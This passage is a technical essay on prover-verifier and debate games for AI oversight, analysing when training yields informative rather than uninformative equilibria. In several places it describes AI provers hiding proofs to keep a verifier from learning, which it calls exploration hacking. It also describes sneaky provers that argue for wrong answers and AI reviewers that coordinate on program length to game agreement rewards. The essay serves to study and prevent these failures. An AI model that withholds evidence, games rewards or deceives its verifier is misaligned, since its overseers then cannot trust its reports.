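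If the verifier moves first and commits to the checking rule, it assigns "bug" a probability of 99% after a 1 and 1% after anything else. The prover again loses 3.33 bits by revealing. But if the prover conceals, the verifier assigns "bug" a probability of 1% for every program, and the prover loses 6.64 bits.

| Prover's average loss in bits | Prover reveals | Prover conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Prover leads and the verifier gives its best reply | 3.33 | 1.00 |
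| Verifier leads with the checking rule | 3.33 | 6.64 |

The verifier has an incentive to lead with this rule because its loss is then about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignores the messages. Any positive weight on the checking rule is enough to make the prover reveal, because sending a 1 then raises the probability of "bug" for faulty programs, while a 0 and a 2 work equally well for correct ones.

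By Anil and colleagues' Theorem 1, when the prover leads, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. The top row of the table proves this. The protocol is complete and sound if the prover reveals and the verifier checks, but this isn't an equilibrium, because the prover would rather conceal. It is an equilibrium for the prover to conceal and the verifier to answer 50%, but then the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of putting out so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true. The failure depends on the shape of the prover's loss, which makes a guaranteed 50% better for the prover than an even chance of 99% or 1%.

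Theorem 2 covers the two orders in which the verifier moves before the prover and the instance. Reaching an equilibrium is then both necessary and sufficient for having a complete and sound protocol. To prove it, suppose the prover can choose its message separately for each instance and every instance has some chance of coming up. Once the verifier has committed to a rule, the prover sends whichever message makes "yes" most likely. The verifier's loss is then zero only if two conditions hold:

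- For a true claim, the most convincing message always gets a "yes". This is completeness.
- For a false claim, even the most convincing message never gets a "yes". This is soundness.

The rules with zero loss are therefore exactly the complete and sound ones. Since at least one such rule is available to the verifier, it always chooses one when it moves first. Conversely, a verifier with a complete and sound rule can't improve on zero loss. A prover that sends valid proofs can't improve either, because it already wins on every true claim and can't win on any false one. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

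Anil and colleagues' own proof wrongly assumes that any mixture of complete and sound rules has zero loss. Suppose one rule accepts only failing inputs written in decimal and another accepts only those written in binary. Each is complete and sound, but an equal mixture accepts each proof only half the time. The mixture therefore has a positive loss, so it isn't an equilibrium and the theorem still holds.

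Theorem 3 assumes that the players choose at the same time, before they know the instance. Every complete and sound protocol is then a Nash equilibrium, for the reasons just given. But other Nash equilibria exist, including the babbling equilibrium of the square-root game, in which the prover conceals information and the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, since neither player can set up a protocol alone.

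Theorems 2 and 3 imply that every equilibrium of the verifier-first game is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Anil and colleagues therefore trained for a Nash equilibrium, which is easier to find, and then tested whether the verifier was robust to a prover trained against it.

### Why the ignoring equilibrium is fragile

In the ignoring equilibrium, the prover always sends 2 and the verifier always gives "bug" a probability of 50%. For this to be an equilibrium, the verifier must also give 50% after a 1, a message it never receives. But its loss would be the same if it gave 60% or 99% after a 1, and in either case the prover would gain by revealing.

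Even an occasional proof is enough to rule out the uninformative equilibrium. Suppose the prover can decide program by program, and sends the proof, a 1, for one faulty program in 100 and a 2 for everything else. Every program that comes with a 1 is faulty, so the verifier's best response to a 1 is now to give "bug" a probability of 99%. Of the other programs, 49.7% are faulty. The prover can therefore raise the probability of "bug" from 49.7% to 99% for any faulty program by sending a 1, so it has no reason to limit proofs to one faulty program in 100.

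As the prover sends more proofs, the verifier rates programs without a proof as less trustworthy. In the table, the verifier is assumed to give its best reply at each stage.

| Faulty programs sent with a proof | Probability of "bug" without a proof | Prover's average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 49.7% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 1.19 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1.91 |
| 100% | 1% | 3.33 |

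At every stage, the prover does better on a faulty program by sending the proof, yet its average loss more than triples because it does increasingly worse on correct programs. Milgrom's salesmen face the same problem when buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality. A prover that foresaw the last row would never send the first proof, which is why it conceals proofs when it moves first.

The incentive to move away from babbling is weak at first. When one faulty program in 100 comes with a proof, the verifier receives a proof for one program in 200 overall, and learning to read proofs lowers its average loss by only about 0.005 bits. A small penalty for reading messages would outweigh that gain. The argument also depends on proofs being impossible to forge.

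### Moving first without a check

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the judge also moves first, but it can guarantee only the accuracy it would have without debate. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has a complete and sound rule, while Chen and colleagues' judge can't check anything.

If the prover in the three-message example could send any message for any program, it would be like the earlier sender who always wants acceptance. The verifier could then not commit to any rule that would bring its average loss below the 1 bit it gets by ignoring the messages.

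Most real checks are imperfect but still useful. If the prover can forge a proof of a fault for 10% of the correct programs, then 91% of the programs that come with a proof are faulty. The verifier's best commitment is to assign those programs a 91% probability of being faulty and the rest 1%, which reduces its loss from 1 bit to 0.25 bits. If the prover can forge proofs for half of the correct programs, the best commitment only reduces the loss to 0.69 bits. The advantage of moving first shrinks steadily as forgery gets easier, and disappears when the prover can forge a proof for every correct program.

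### When the verifier can't avoid mistakes

Theorem 2 also requires a rule that never makes a mistake, which is a strong restriction. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a verifier that can never accept a false claim can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. A verifier that may ask random questions and accept a small risk of error can handle every problem in PSPACE, which is widely believed to be a much larger class.

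Hammond and Adam-Day therefore consider protocols that allow errors. They call a protocol valid if its error rates on true claims (ε_c) and false claims (ε_s) add up to less than 1. They state in Proposition 7 that, under this definition, being a verifier-first equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

The counterexample has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, and the odd-numbered claims are true. The prover's messages are also numbers from 0 to 3, and it can use only a limited set of strategies. The verifier accepts messages 1 and 2 with probability 5/8, and messages 0 and 1 with probability 3/8, so it always accepts message 1. The prover sends 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, so the verifier accepts every true claim. No strategy available to the prover gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8. The protocol is therefore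 valid, with error rates that add up to 5/8.

However, it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance of success from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0 for claim 2. So a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. The failure is mild, because the verifier's error rates stay within the same limits after the prover switches.

An invalid equilibrium would be a more serious problem, but the published example of one contains an error. In the equilibrium that Hammond and Adam-Day describe, the prover sends message 3 for claim 3. The prover has a better strategy, which sends message 1 for claim 3, always succeeds on that claim, and does as well on the others. The verifier's best commitment in their game is to use its two rules equally often, and that commitment is valid.

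A different example shows that their conclusion is still right. Suppose the verifier has time to run only one of two tests, A or B, on the prover's evidence. Of 100 claims, 30 are true and pass both tests, 60 are false and pass only test B, and 10 are false and pass only test A.

If the verifier tosses a coin to choose the test, it accepts every true claim and half of the false ones. These error rates of 0 and ½ make the protocol valid. But a verifier that minimises its average loss always uses test A, which catches the 60 common false claims. Of the 40 claims that pass, 30 are true, so the verifier assigns each of those 40 a 75% probability of "yes". Its average loss is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.70 for the coin toss.

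The verifier now accepts the ten rare false claims as often as the true ones. Its error rates are 25% and 75%, which add up to 1, so the protocol isn't valid. The verdicts are still much better than guesses on average, so this isn't a babbling equilibrium. A verifier that accepted whatever passed test A would be right about 90 claims in 100, compared with 70 if it rejected everything. But an AI system that could choose which claims to put forward would choose from the ten rare false ones.

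To repair the protocol, Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier exchange several messages with the prover, and they replace average losses with worst-case ones. Let ε_c now be the verifier's error rate on whichever true claim it handles worst, and ε_s its error rate on whichever false claim it handles worst. The new losses are

L_v = ε_c + ε_s and L_p = ε_c − ε_s.

A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts every claim with the same probability loses exactly 1, and a valid protocol always loses less. In the example with two tests, the verifier also loses 1 if it always uses test A but only ½ if it tosses a coin, so the coin toss is now the better choice. Hammond and Adam-Day state in Theorem 8 that if a problem has a valid protocol, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game. The approximation margin is wide enough to include every valid protocol,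 even one whose error rates add up to 0.99.

Worst-case losses are hard to train on, because a sample of claims may not contain the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which training on the average is good enough, but these don't always hold. They also propose adding an adversary, a third player that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier is most often wrong. The verifier then trains on those two claims. If the adversary always finds the worst pair, the equilibria are the same as before.

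### What economists found about commitment

Economists have studied a similar problem in which the judge can announce a rule and stick to it. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a speaker who always wants a listener to accept a request. The speaker knows two facts, and the listener can check only one. In the paper's first example, each fact is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the listener wants to accept if the two numbers sum to at least 1.

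A listener who ignores the speaker can check one number and accept if it is at least ½, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the listener instead commits to accepting whenever the speaker points to a number that the check confirms is at least 2/3, the listener is wrong only a sixth of the time. This rule rejects some deserving speakers with two middling numbers and accepts some undeserving ones with one high number and one very low one.

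Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule does better. Take one request that deserves acceptance and two that don't, each sharing a different fact with the deserving one. The listener's error rates on these three requests must add up to at least 1. When the listener hears the case for the deserving request, it may wrongly reject it. It may accept without checking, and then both undeserving speakers can succeed by making the same case. Or it may check one fact and accept, and then the speaker whose undeserving request shares that fact can succeed.

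The verifier with two tests faces the same limit. With the coin toss, its error rates on the true claims, the common false claims and the rare false claims are 0, ½ and ½. When it minimises its average loss, they are ¼, 0 and ¾. Both sets add up to 1. By committing to a rule, the verifier can choose how to divide its errors among the three kinds of claim, but it can't bring the total below 1 without a better check.

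Glazer and Rubinstein also found that when there are finitely many possible requests, the listener's best rule with commitment is also what the listener does in some equilibrium without commitment. In that equilibrium, some speakers claim to deserve acceptance even though they have no chance of getting it, which keeps the listener willing to check the fact specified by the rule. But the game without commitment has other equilibria too. In one equilibrium of the two-number example, the speaker talks at random, and the listener ignores what the speaker says, checks one number and is wrong a quarter of the time.

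Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, found conditions that rule out the worse equilibria without any commitment. In one of their examples, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. The professor can't forge evidence but can hide it.

| Professor's evidence | Probability | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Negative only | 25% | 30 |
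| Positive only | 20% | 102 |
| Both positive and negative | 5% | 42 |

In the informative equilibrium, professors show positive evidence and hide negative evidence. The dean pays 90 to those who show positive evidence and 50 to the rest, which is what each group is worth on average. Committing in advance wouldn't help the dean. To get professors with negative evidence to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing, although they are worth less than those who have no evidence.

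The game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 60. If the dean's loss is the squared difference between pay and worth, it averages 594 in this equilibrium and 294 in the informative one. Babbling is sustained by the dean's belief that anyone who showed positive evidence would probably also be hiding negative evidence, and so would be worth only 42.

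Hart and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people lean slightly towards the truth. A professor who would earn the same either way reveals everything, and every professor has a tiny chance of revealing everything regardless. Positive evidence shown alone then sometimes comes from professors who have no other evidence. If nobody else shows it, the dean must conclude that whoever does is worth 102, so professors with positive evidence will want to show it. The ignoring equilibrium is fragile for the same reason when a prover occasionally sends a proof. Hart and colleagues prove that in all games of this kind, every truth-leaning equilibrium gives the same payoffs as the best rule the dean could commit to.

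In all of these models, a judge that commits does no better than it would in its best equilibrium without commitment. Hörner and Onuchic found the same for a judge that has to pick one of two speakers. Committing only protects the judge from the worse equilibria, and the judge may not need that protection if the prover or speaker already leans towards the truth.

### Can a verifier commit if developers keep retraining it?

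In these models, a judge that commits never revises its rule after seeing how the other player responds. But a verifier's rule does change in this way during training. If developers retrain the verifier on the prover's latest messages, it is responding to the prover, even if they trained the verifier first.

Commitment can also increase the verifier's loss at first. Suppose the prover in the three-message example is concealing. A verifier committed to the checking rule assigns "bug" a probability of 1% for every program, although half of them are faulty, and loses 3.33 bits on average. It could reduce its loss to 1 bit by assigning 50% instead. The checking rule gives a lower loss only after the prover has switched to revealing, when the verifier's loss falls to 0.01 bits. If developers let the verifier minimise its current loss at every step, it may abandon the rule before the prover has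 had time to respond.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe how to approximate a verifier-first equilibrium with gradient methods. The verifier has to learn much more slowly than the prover, so that the prover is always close to its best reply. Each of the verifier's updates also has to account for how the prover will respond to the change. Calculating this response exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so developers would have to approximate it. Anil and colleagues, who were looking for a Nash equilibrium, instead found it useful to update the verifier several times for each prover update, partly to keep the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training.

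A fast-learning verifier can rule out uninformative equilibria if the prover doesn't look ahead. Suppose the verifier assigns "bug" a probability of 99% after a proof and 50% otherwise. Revealing cuts the prover's loss in the current round by 0.49 bits, from 1 to 0.51. The verifier then retrains and learns that programs without a proof are correct, which raises the prover's loss in the next round by 2.33 bits, from 1 to 3.33. A prover that minimized only its current loss would therefore reveal, but one that gave the next round more than about 21% as much weight as the current one would conceal.

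Ordinary training rewards a prover only for the current verdict, which favours revealing proofs. A prover that could predict how developers retrain the verifier, and that optimised for later rewards too, could withhold its proofs to keep the verifier from learning. This would be a form of exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues worry about. Developers could remove the incentive by fixing in advance how the verifier treats a claim without a proof, and retraining only the rest of its rule. In the example, a prover that faced a fixed 1% for every program without a proof would gain nothing by withholding proofs, however far ahead it planned.

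## Which rewards rule out uninformative equilibria?

In the three-message example, a prover that moved first concealed its proofs, even though each would have convinced the verifier. It did so because its reward was the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigned to "bug". Under some other rewards, it would have revealed everything.

### The shape of the prover's reward

Suppose again that half the programs have a bug. The prover commits to a strategy, and the verifier replies with its honest belief that the program has a bug, kept between 1% and 99%. Let μ₀ be the verifier's belief before reading the prover's message, μ its belief afterwards, and f(μ) the prover's reward.

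By Bayes's rule, the verifier's beliefs after the different messages must average to μ₀, so if some messages raise its belief, others must lower it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender that commits first can produce any spread of beliefs with this average. The prover's problem is therefore to choose a spread that maximizes the average of f(μ).

If f is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, then

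E[f(μ)] ≤ f(E[μ]) = f(μ₀),

and the prover does best by revealing nothing. If f is convex, the inequality is reversed and the prover does best by revealing everything. If f is a straight line, all spreads pay the same. The table gives the prover's average reward for one function of each kind.

| Prover's reward | No proofs | Proofs for half the faulty programs | Proofs for all faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|
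| log₂ μ (concave) | −1.00 | −1.19 | −3.33 |
| μ (linear) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| μ² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, the prover loses so much when that probability is 1% that its gains on faulty programs can't make up for it. If the reward is the square of the probability instead, the prover gains more from a rise from 50% to 99% than it loses from a fall from 50% to 1%.

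If the prover is rewarded for the verdict itself, and the verifier accepts whenever its belief is at least 50%, the prover's reward jumps from 0 to 1 at that belief, so it is neither concave nor convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts nobody without an investigation and 30 defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

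The judge learns from this investigation that the other 40 defendants are innocent. But she is right about 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, or 70% of the cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. A prover that moves first and cares only about the verdict will likewise choose messages that don't improve the verifier's accuracy.

Changing the shape of the reward helps only if the prover commits to its strategy first. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender commits publicly, so the receiver always knows what a message means, and they note that this eliminates babbling. If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, the verifier can ignore the messages and always report a probability of 50%. A prover rewarded with the square of that probability, μ², then gets 0.25 whatever it sends, so it has no reason to send proofs.

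### A judge that ignores every message

This suggests testing any reward by working out the sender's best replies to a judge that gives its best verdict without reading the messages. If one of those replies is uninformative, babbling is an equilibrium. If they all contain something this judge could use, it would do better to start reading, so babbling isn't an equilibrium.

No reward for persuasion alone rules out uninformative equilibria, because in such an equilibrium every message leads to the same verdict and earns the same reward. This holds for concave and convex rewards, for rewards for winning a debate, and for judges that have a perfect check but don't use it.

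Giving the sender the same goal as the judge doesn't rule out babbling either, as in the case of Sally and Rayco. Both players get a lower reward from babbling than from an informative equilibrium, but neither can reach the informative equilibrium by changing strategy alone.

Developers could also reward the sender for influencing the judge, for example by how far its message moves the judge's probability. This doesn't rule out uninformative equilibria either, because every message gets zero reward when the judge ignores them all. It also creates a bad incentive when the judge does listen. Suppose the judge starts with a 30% probability that a program has a bug and believes what it reads. "There is a bug" moves the probability up to 99%, and "there is no bug" moves it down to 1%. The sender gets 0.69 for the first message and 0.29 for the second, so it reports a bug in every program, and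 the judge learns to ignore it.

Eccles and colleagues added separate incentives for speakers and listeners that have to invent a shared language. One rewards the speaker when its messages vary with what it observes, and the other rewards the listener when its actions vary with the messages. The speaker's incentive doesn't depend on the listener, so it discourages purely random messages even when the listener ignores them. But a prover could earn this reward by reporting the length of each program, which may have nothing to do with bugs. The listener's incentive discourages ignoring messages, which is useful between partners but risky for a judge whose senders want to mislead it.

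Passing the test doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The small penalty for lying passes, for example, yet it left the judge's accuracy at 70%.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes part of the prover's reward independent of the verifier. The prover writes a solution to a mathematics problem, ending in a final answer. The verifier gives the solution a score v between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Before each problem, the prover is randomly assigned to be helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should give a right answer and a sneaky prover a wrong one, and both should convince the verifier.

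Let q be 1 if the answer fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

- Role condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. An answer that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing they are.
- Persuasion condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among answers that fit the role, more convincing solutions earn more.

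A reward of 1 + v when the answer fits the prover's role, and 0 otherwise, meets both conditions. A reward of v alone, which Kirchner and colleagues also tried, violates the role condition because a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a convincing right one.

Now suppose the verifier gives every solution a score of 0.5. With the reward of 1 + v, a helpful prover gets 1.5 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so it still answers correctly, and the sneaky prover still answers wrongly. If the verifier initially considers 100 answers equally likely, and the sneaky prover picks a wrong one at random, then the answer in a solution has a 50% chance of being right, up from 1% before the verifier read the solution. The messages therefore remain informative about the answer even though the verifier ignores them.

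The same doesn't hold for yes-or-no questions if both roles are equally common. Of 100 square-root programs, the helpful prover would report a bug in the 30 faulty ones and the sneaky prover in the 70 correct ones. If a coin toss assigns the role for each program, the judge sees bug reports for about 15 faulty programs and 35 correct ones. A reported program is then 30% likely to be faulty, the same as before the report.

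Even with 100 possible answers, a verifier that can't solve the problem may be unable to improve on scoring every solution 0.5, since half of them are right. To do better, it needs arguments it can check, but the role condition requires only answers. The persuasion condition rewards checkable arguments only if the verifier's score depends on them. If both provers send answers without arguments and the verifier never looks for arguments, none of the three has an incentive to change. The roles alone therefore don't remove every equilibrium in which the verifier is useless.

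Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 deals with this by having the verifier move first. It assumes that provers can choose any solution to each problem, and that the verifier's loss is zero only if it gives a score of 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every incorrect one. Under these assumptions, the strategies form a verifier-first equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write.

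One direction of the proof starts from players with these properties. The helpful prover already gets r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover gets r(0, 1) and can't do better, because the verifier scores all wrong solutions 0 and the role condition gives right ones a lower reward. The verifier's loss is already zero, so it can't improve either.

For the other direction, the verifier's loss must be zero in any verifier-first equilibrium, because the proof assumes that the verifier can choose a rule with zero loss. By the role condition, the helpful prover gives right answers and the sneaky prover wrong ones, so the verifier scores these 1 and 0. The verifier must also score every other wrong solution 0. If it scored one above 0, then by the persuasion condition the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by sending that solution, so the players wouldn't be in equilibrium.

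The verifier doesn't need to recognise every correct solution. It could accept only those written in short steps it can check, as long as every problem has such a solution and no wrong one passes. But the proof doesn't apply if the verifier can't avoid all mistakes. Anil and colleagues' theorem for verifiers that lead also required a rule without errors.

The reward that worked best in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments departs from the two conditions. A solution that scores above the average for its problem gets the difference as its reward if it fits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. All other solutions get −1. A right answer from the helpful prover that scores slightly below average therefore gets −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average gets −0.5. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to put convincing the verifier ahead of fitting the role.

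This reward fails the ignoring-judge test. If the verifier gives all solutions the same score, none is above average, so right and wrong ones both earn −1. But training doesn't start from such a verifier. In each round the verifier trains first, on equal numbers of labeled right and wrong solutions, and the earliest of these come from a model not yet trained in either role. By the time the provers start earning rewards, the verifier has had a chance to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the training data do more than the reward to prevent babbling.

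Both the roles and these data require known correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers, and they expect their setup to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. On a question without a known answer, nobody can compute q, so only the reward for persuasion is left. The hope is that a prover and verifier trained on questions with known answers will behave the same way on questions without them, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this.

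### What the sneaky role contributes

Without the sneaky prover, the verifier in this game would see only the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct at equilibrium. A verifier that accepted everything would then have zero loss, and the helpful prover would earn its maximum reward. This would be an equilibrium even with the verifier leading, and the verifier would accept any wrong solution that someone later showed it. The sneaky prover prevents this by supplying wrong solutions, and the persuasion condition makes that prover look for the ones the verifier is most likely to accept.

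The two roles can also give the verifier a shortcut. If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can learn to tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics. At equilibrium the sneaky prover would copy the helpful style to raise its score, but training may take a long time to reach that equilibrium.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) analyses a related game in which removing the sneaky role leads to excessive rejection. A searcher model collects documents, and a generator model either uses them to answer a question or abstains because they seem insufficient. In the simplified game, evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator commits to answering whenever the difficulty is at most some threshold θ. Helpful and sneaky searchers both look for sufficient evidence, but the helpful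 searcher looks for evidence the generator will accept, while the sneaky one looks for evidence so hard to use that the generator will reject it.

The generator also meets insufficient evidence, on which it should abstain, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let α, β and γ be the weights in its reward on insufficient evidence, the helpful searcher's evidence and the sneaky searcher's evidence. Let c be its chance of answering correctly from the hardest sufficient evidence. At equilibrium the helpful searcher picks difficulty 0 and the sneaky one difficulty 1, so the generator's reward is

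α(1 − θ) + β, plus γc if θ = 1.

The best threshold is either 0, which gives α + β, or 1, which gives β + γc. Without the sneaky searcher, γ is 0 and the generator chooses 0. The helpful searcher then supplies only the easiest evidence, and the generator accepts nothing harder. Park and colleagues call this outcome trivial, but the generator still responds to the evidence, so this isn't babbling.

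Including the sneaky searcher is enough only if γc exceeds α. If α is 1 and c is 0.8, meaning the generator answers correctly from the hardest evidence 80% of the time, γ has to exceed 1.25. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has no such threshold. It holds for any positive share of sneaky solutions, because the verifier can avoid mistakes on all of them and doesn't have to trade one kind of error for another. If the verifier did make mistakes, the share of sneaky solutions would matter in the same way. Park and colleagues don't use a sneaky searcher in their own training, but imitate one by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence.

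### Separating the answer from the argument

Kirchner and colleagues trained a helpful prover both to find the right answer and to argue for it in a way that a weaker verifier can follow. This made the prover less accurate than training it for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* splits the work between two models. Developers first train a solver to get answers right, even if its reasoning is hard to follow, and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check.

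The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator should keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and make it convincing. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and should argue for a different one. The rewards meet the same two conditions as before, except that the faithful translator now fits its role by agreeing with the solver. At every verifier-first equilibrium, the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts its translation if that answer is right, and the verifier rejects all wrong solutions. When the solver is wrong, both translators argue for wrong answers and the verifier rejects both. Conversely, any strategies with these properties form a verifier-first equilibrium.

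The faithful translator earns more by keeping the solver's answer even if the verifier ignores everything. Its messages are then exactly as accurate as the solver. If the solver is right 60% of the time, 60% of the faithful translations are right too. As before, whether they also contain an argument the verifier can check depends on the verifier paying attention.

In the theorem, the faithful translator's reward can be computed without true answers, because a program can compare the translator's answer with the solver's. The rest of the game does require true answers, because the verifier learns from labelled solutions and developers must know which answers are wrong to reward the sneaky translator. The reward used in training also differs from the theorem's. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses more reward the further its score exceeds the average, so developers need the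 true answer to compute this reward too. A translation gets −2 if it doesn't fit the role or doesn't score above average. If the verifier gave every translation the same score, all of them would get −2 and the translator would have no reason to be faithful. Kirchner and colleagues' training reward has the same gap.

### Paying for information

A more direct approach is to reward messages for being informative. Chen and colleagues propose paying each debater the mutual information between its message and the true answer, given what the judge has already seen:

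I(Y; mᵢ | X, earlier messages).

The judge's verdict doesn't appear in this formula, so ignoring the debate doesn't reduce the debater's reward. Suppose the judge knows only that 30 programs in 100 are faulty. A debater that always reports the truth earns 0.88 bits per program on average, and one that tosses a coin earns nothing.

A debater that always reports the opposite of the truth also earns 0.88 bits, although a fixed judge that took its reports literally would be wrong about every program. The reward depends only on how informative the reports are, so developers need something else to secure honesty.

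With two debaters, even this reward doesn't always rule out babbling. In the earlier game, Alice and Bob each see a card that is equally likely to show 0 or 1, and the judge has to say whether the cards differ. If Bob reports at random, the judge learns nothing about the answer from Alice's card, so an honest report earns her zero bits. The same is true for Bob if Alice reports at random, so when both babble, neither gains by stopping. Chen and colleagues' comparison with other debates doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that the debaters reach the best equilibrium.

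They also state that any positive amount of information makes the judge strictly more accurate. The debater with the worried tone is a counterexample, since it gave the judge 0.08 bits of information and the judge's accuracy stayed at 70%.

Developers also have to be able to compute the reward. For a single message, a natural measure is the change in the log-probability that the judge assigns to the true answer. A failing input that raises the judge's probability of a bug from 30% to 100% earns a reward of log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. A proof that a program is correct would raise the judge's probability of correctness from 70% to 100% and earn 0.51 bits. Over 30 faulty programs and 70 correct ones, the average reward is 0.88 bits. The calculation requires the true answer, so developers can do it only for questions they can already settle.

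The reward also needs probabilities, and whether it passes the ignoring-judge test depends on which model supplies them. If they come from the judge in the game, a judge that ignores the messages gives the same probability before and after each one, so every message gets zero reward. Developers could instead train a separate model to predict the true answer as well as possible from the messages. That model would still be trained to use the messages after the judge had started ignoring them, but it can learn to do so only if it sees some informative ones. It also needs limits like the judge's, because a predictor powerful enough to find the bug from the code alone would predict no better after seeing a failing input, and the message containing that input would get no reward.

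Chen and colleagues prompted each debater to supply evidence the other had missed, but didn't train debaters on this reward. They suggest training on information gain as future work.

### Paying reviewers for agreement

Peer prediction tries to reward accurate reports without using the true answers, by comparing the reports of several people or models. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed such a reward for online workers and for students who grade one another. In their model, workers answer yes-or-no questions and can either guess or make an effort, which gives them a better-than-random idea of the right answer. The organiser sees neither their effort nor the right answers.

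To stop workers from all giving the same answer to every task, Dasgupta and Ghosh pay them for agreeing but subtract the agreement expected by chance, given how often each says "yes" on other tasks. Suppose two AI reviewers report on square-root programs, 30% of which are faulty. If both are always right, they always agree. Two unrelated reports with the same frequencies would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, so the reward is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

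| How both reviewers report | Agreement | Expected anyway | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no bug" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Honestly, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Honestly, always right | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

If reviewers were rewarded only for agreeing, those who always answer "no bug" would get more than honest ones who are right 80% of the time. With the subtraction, the honest reviewers get more. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in their model gives any worker a higher reward.

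Babbling is still an equilibrium. A reviewer whose reports don't depend on the truth has the same effect here as a judge that ignores messages. If one reviewer always answers "no bug", the other earns zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to spend effort checking programs.

Ensuring that babbling earns no reward is still useful because it lets developers recognise babbling. They could train several pairs of reviewers and discard those whose reward stayed near zero, without knowing any of the true answers.

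Dasgupta and Ghosh also found that full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The organiser doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are. For example, if a reviewer's partner is a perfectly accurate trusted reviewer 1% of the time and otherwise always answers "no bug", an accurate honest report earns 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.0042 on average, and babbling earns nothing.

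A gain of 0.0042 disappears if checking a program reduces the reward by more than that, unless developers scale up the reward. Training that stops within 0.005 of an equilibrium could also stop at babbling. Kirchner and colleagues' game uses true answers for every question, which gives a much stronger incentive than an occasional trusted report. When the verifier scored everything 0.5, the reward of 1 + v gave the helpful prover 1.5 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

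The guarantee also depends on the reviewers having nothing to agree on except the truth. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a worker who makes no effort can only guess at random, but two copies of an AI system can easily coordinate on some other feature of the programs. Suppose half the programs are longer than 50 lines, length is unrelated to bugs, and both reviewers report a bug in every long program and no others. They always agree, when chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so each earns 0.50. This is more than they would earn by being honest and always right, and it takes less work.

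Developers who discarded low-reward pairs would keep this one, and adding a few trusted reviewers wouldn't remove the equilibrium either. If 1% of partners were trusted, following length would still earn an average reward of 0.495, compared with 0.0042 for reporting honestly. Honesty would earn more only if over 54% of partners were trusted.

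## Does joint training escape uninformative equilibria in small games?

Anil and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier together on two small problems. The first, which they call the binary erasure channel, can be solved by hand. It resembles the three-message game in which the prover could reveal or conceal, but the prover can now choose how often to send each message, and a 0 is also a proof.

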